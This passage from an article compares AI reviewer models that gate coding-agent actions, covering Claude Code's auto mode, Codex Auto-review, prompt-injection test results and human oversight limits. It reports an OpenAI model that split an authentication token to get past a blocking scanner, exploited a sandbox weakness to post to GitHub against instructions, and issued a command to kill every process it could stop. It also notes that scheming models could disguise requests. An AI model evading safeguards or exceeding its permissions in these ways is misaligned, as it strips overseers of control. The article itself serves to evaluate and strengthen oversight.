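More conversation made the reviewer stricter, but it still couldn't tell a dangerous tool from a harmless one. Predicting the effects reduced harm further but didn't reduce false alarms. Only showing the reviewer the observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms. This remedies the informed oversight problem in practice by giving the reviewer evidence about the action that doesn't depend on the agent's account of it.

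Replacing the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper reduced harm on these tasks from 62.7% to 6.9%, and from 14.8% to 10.0% on a separate set of 682 tasks where the danger was not always hidden in a tool. Running the command first works only for effects that the system can contain and reverse. A harmful program could also detect the test environment or delay its damage, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

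### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex relies more on its sandbox, and the reviewer judges only requests to act outside it, such as contacting a new website or editing files elsewhere on the computer. The reviewer would therefore never judge most of the harmful actions in the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, because those actions happen inside the project.

The Codex reviewer also reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, which give it more evidence about where information came from but also expose it more to the agent's arguments and to hostile text. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Codex doesn't run the action if the reviewer times out or returns a malformed verdict. OpenAI has Codex report timeouts separately from denials so that the agent doesn't take a timeout to mean that the action was unsafe.

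Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval. It approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved, which suggests a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% if the users were right. But fatigued users approve some requests they should reject, so a few of Auto-review's denials may have been correct.

OpenAI measured Auto-review's misses on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to try to make the agent run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional misses were not serious. Auto-review's miss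 rate on overeager actions was 9.7%, compared with 17% for Claude Code's classifier. However, the classifier was tested on real actions, and synthetic ones may be easier, so the difference doesn't show that Auto-review is better.

The only direct comparison comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read.

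| System | Attacks that succeeded without the reviewer | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% | 0% |

Nearly all of Claude Code's advantage came from the models, which resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer. Auto mode reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.09% to zero, a change too small to show how much it added. Codex improved much more with its protections on, but that mode also limits the agent with a sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

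Trębacz and colleagues warn that people and automated attackers have misled the reviewer into approving commands. They also say the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that schemes, meaning one that strategically hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Judging a sequence of actions

A series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never have approved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because the command contained an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split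 the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner.

In another case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and used it to submit its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

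OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions for signs that the model is evading a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Claude Code's classifier also receives earlier tool calls, but it judges the next action rather than where the whole sequence is leading.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small number of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low-severity, but it gives no rates. One of the misses, which some people would not call minor, was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

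This kind of monitor can't replace a check on each action, because a pattern may become clear only after several steps, and one of those steps may already have deleted a database. The monitor also needs a person who is available when it pauses the session and can make sense of hours of the agent's work.

### When a person should decide

Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who carefully review every action. It recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A reviewer model is therefore best suited to replace human approval for frequent, recoverable actions, which people tend to approve without reading.

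For riskier actions, a reviewer model can screen requests first so that a person has fewer decisions to make. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A person can read five requests carefully, but after approving 300 harmless ones is likely to approve a malicious one too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument for sending people only uncertain or high-impact actions. The person then never sees the dangerous actions that the reviewer mistakes for safe ones. The Consensus also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

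A reviewer can also check actions that a person has already approved. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers rejected only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Codex does this when a user overrides a denial. The user can approve one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action.

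Adding a check can block a lot of legitimate work. Of 1,215 requests with definite answers, the best reviewer Jing and colleagues tested wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten. Adding a second reviewer and requiring both to agree removed the one wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests.

People may be more useful before the agent starts. Users reject plans far more often than individual actions, perhaps because a plan describes the agent's intentions in terms users can judge. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, proposes that agents confirm the goal and scope of a task first. This could also help reviewer models avoid misjudging what the user consented to. If the approved plan says that the agent will force-push one named branch, a reviewer that receives the plan no longer has to infer whether "clean up" covered the force-push.

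General rules set in advance seem to work less well. In Yan's experiment, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Reviewing actions afterwards can reveal what the reviewer model missed and supply new test cases, but only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. Later review also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. Wu and colleagues tested a system that showed the agent its changes after each command and let it undo them. Of their 682 tasks, 21.2% ended in harm, slightly more than with no safeguard, because an agent can restore a deleted file but can't take back a password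 it has already sent.
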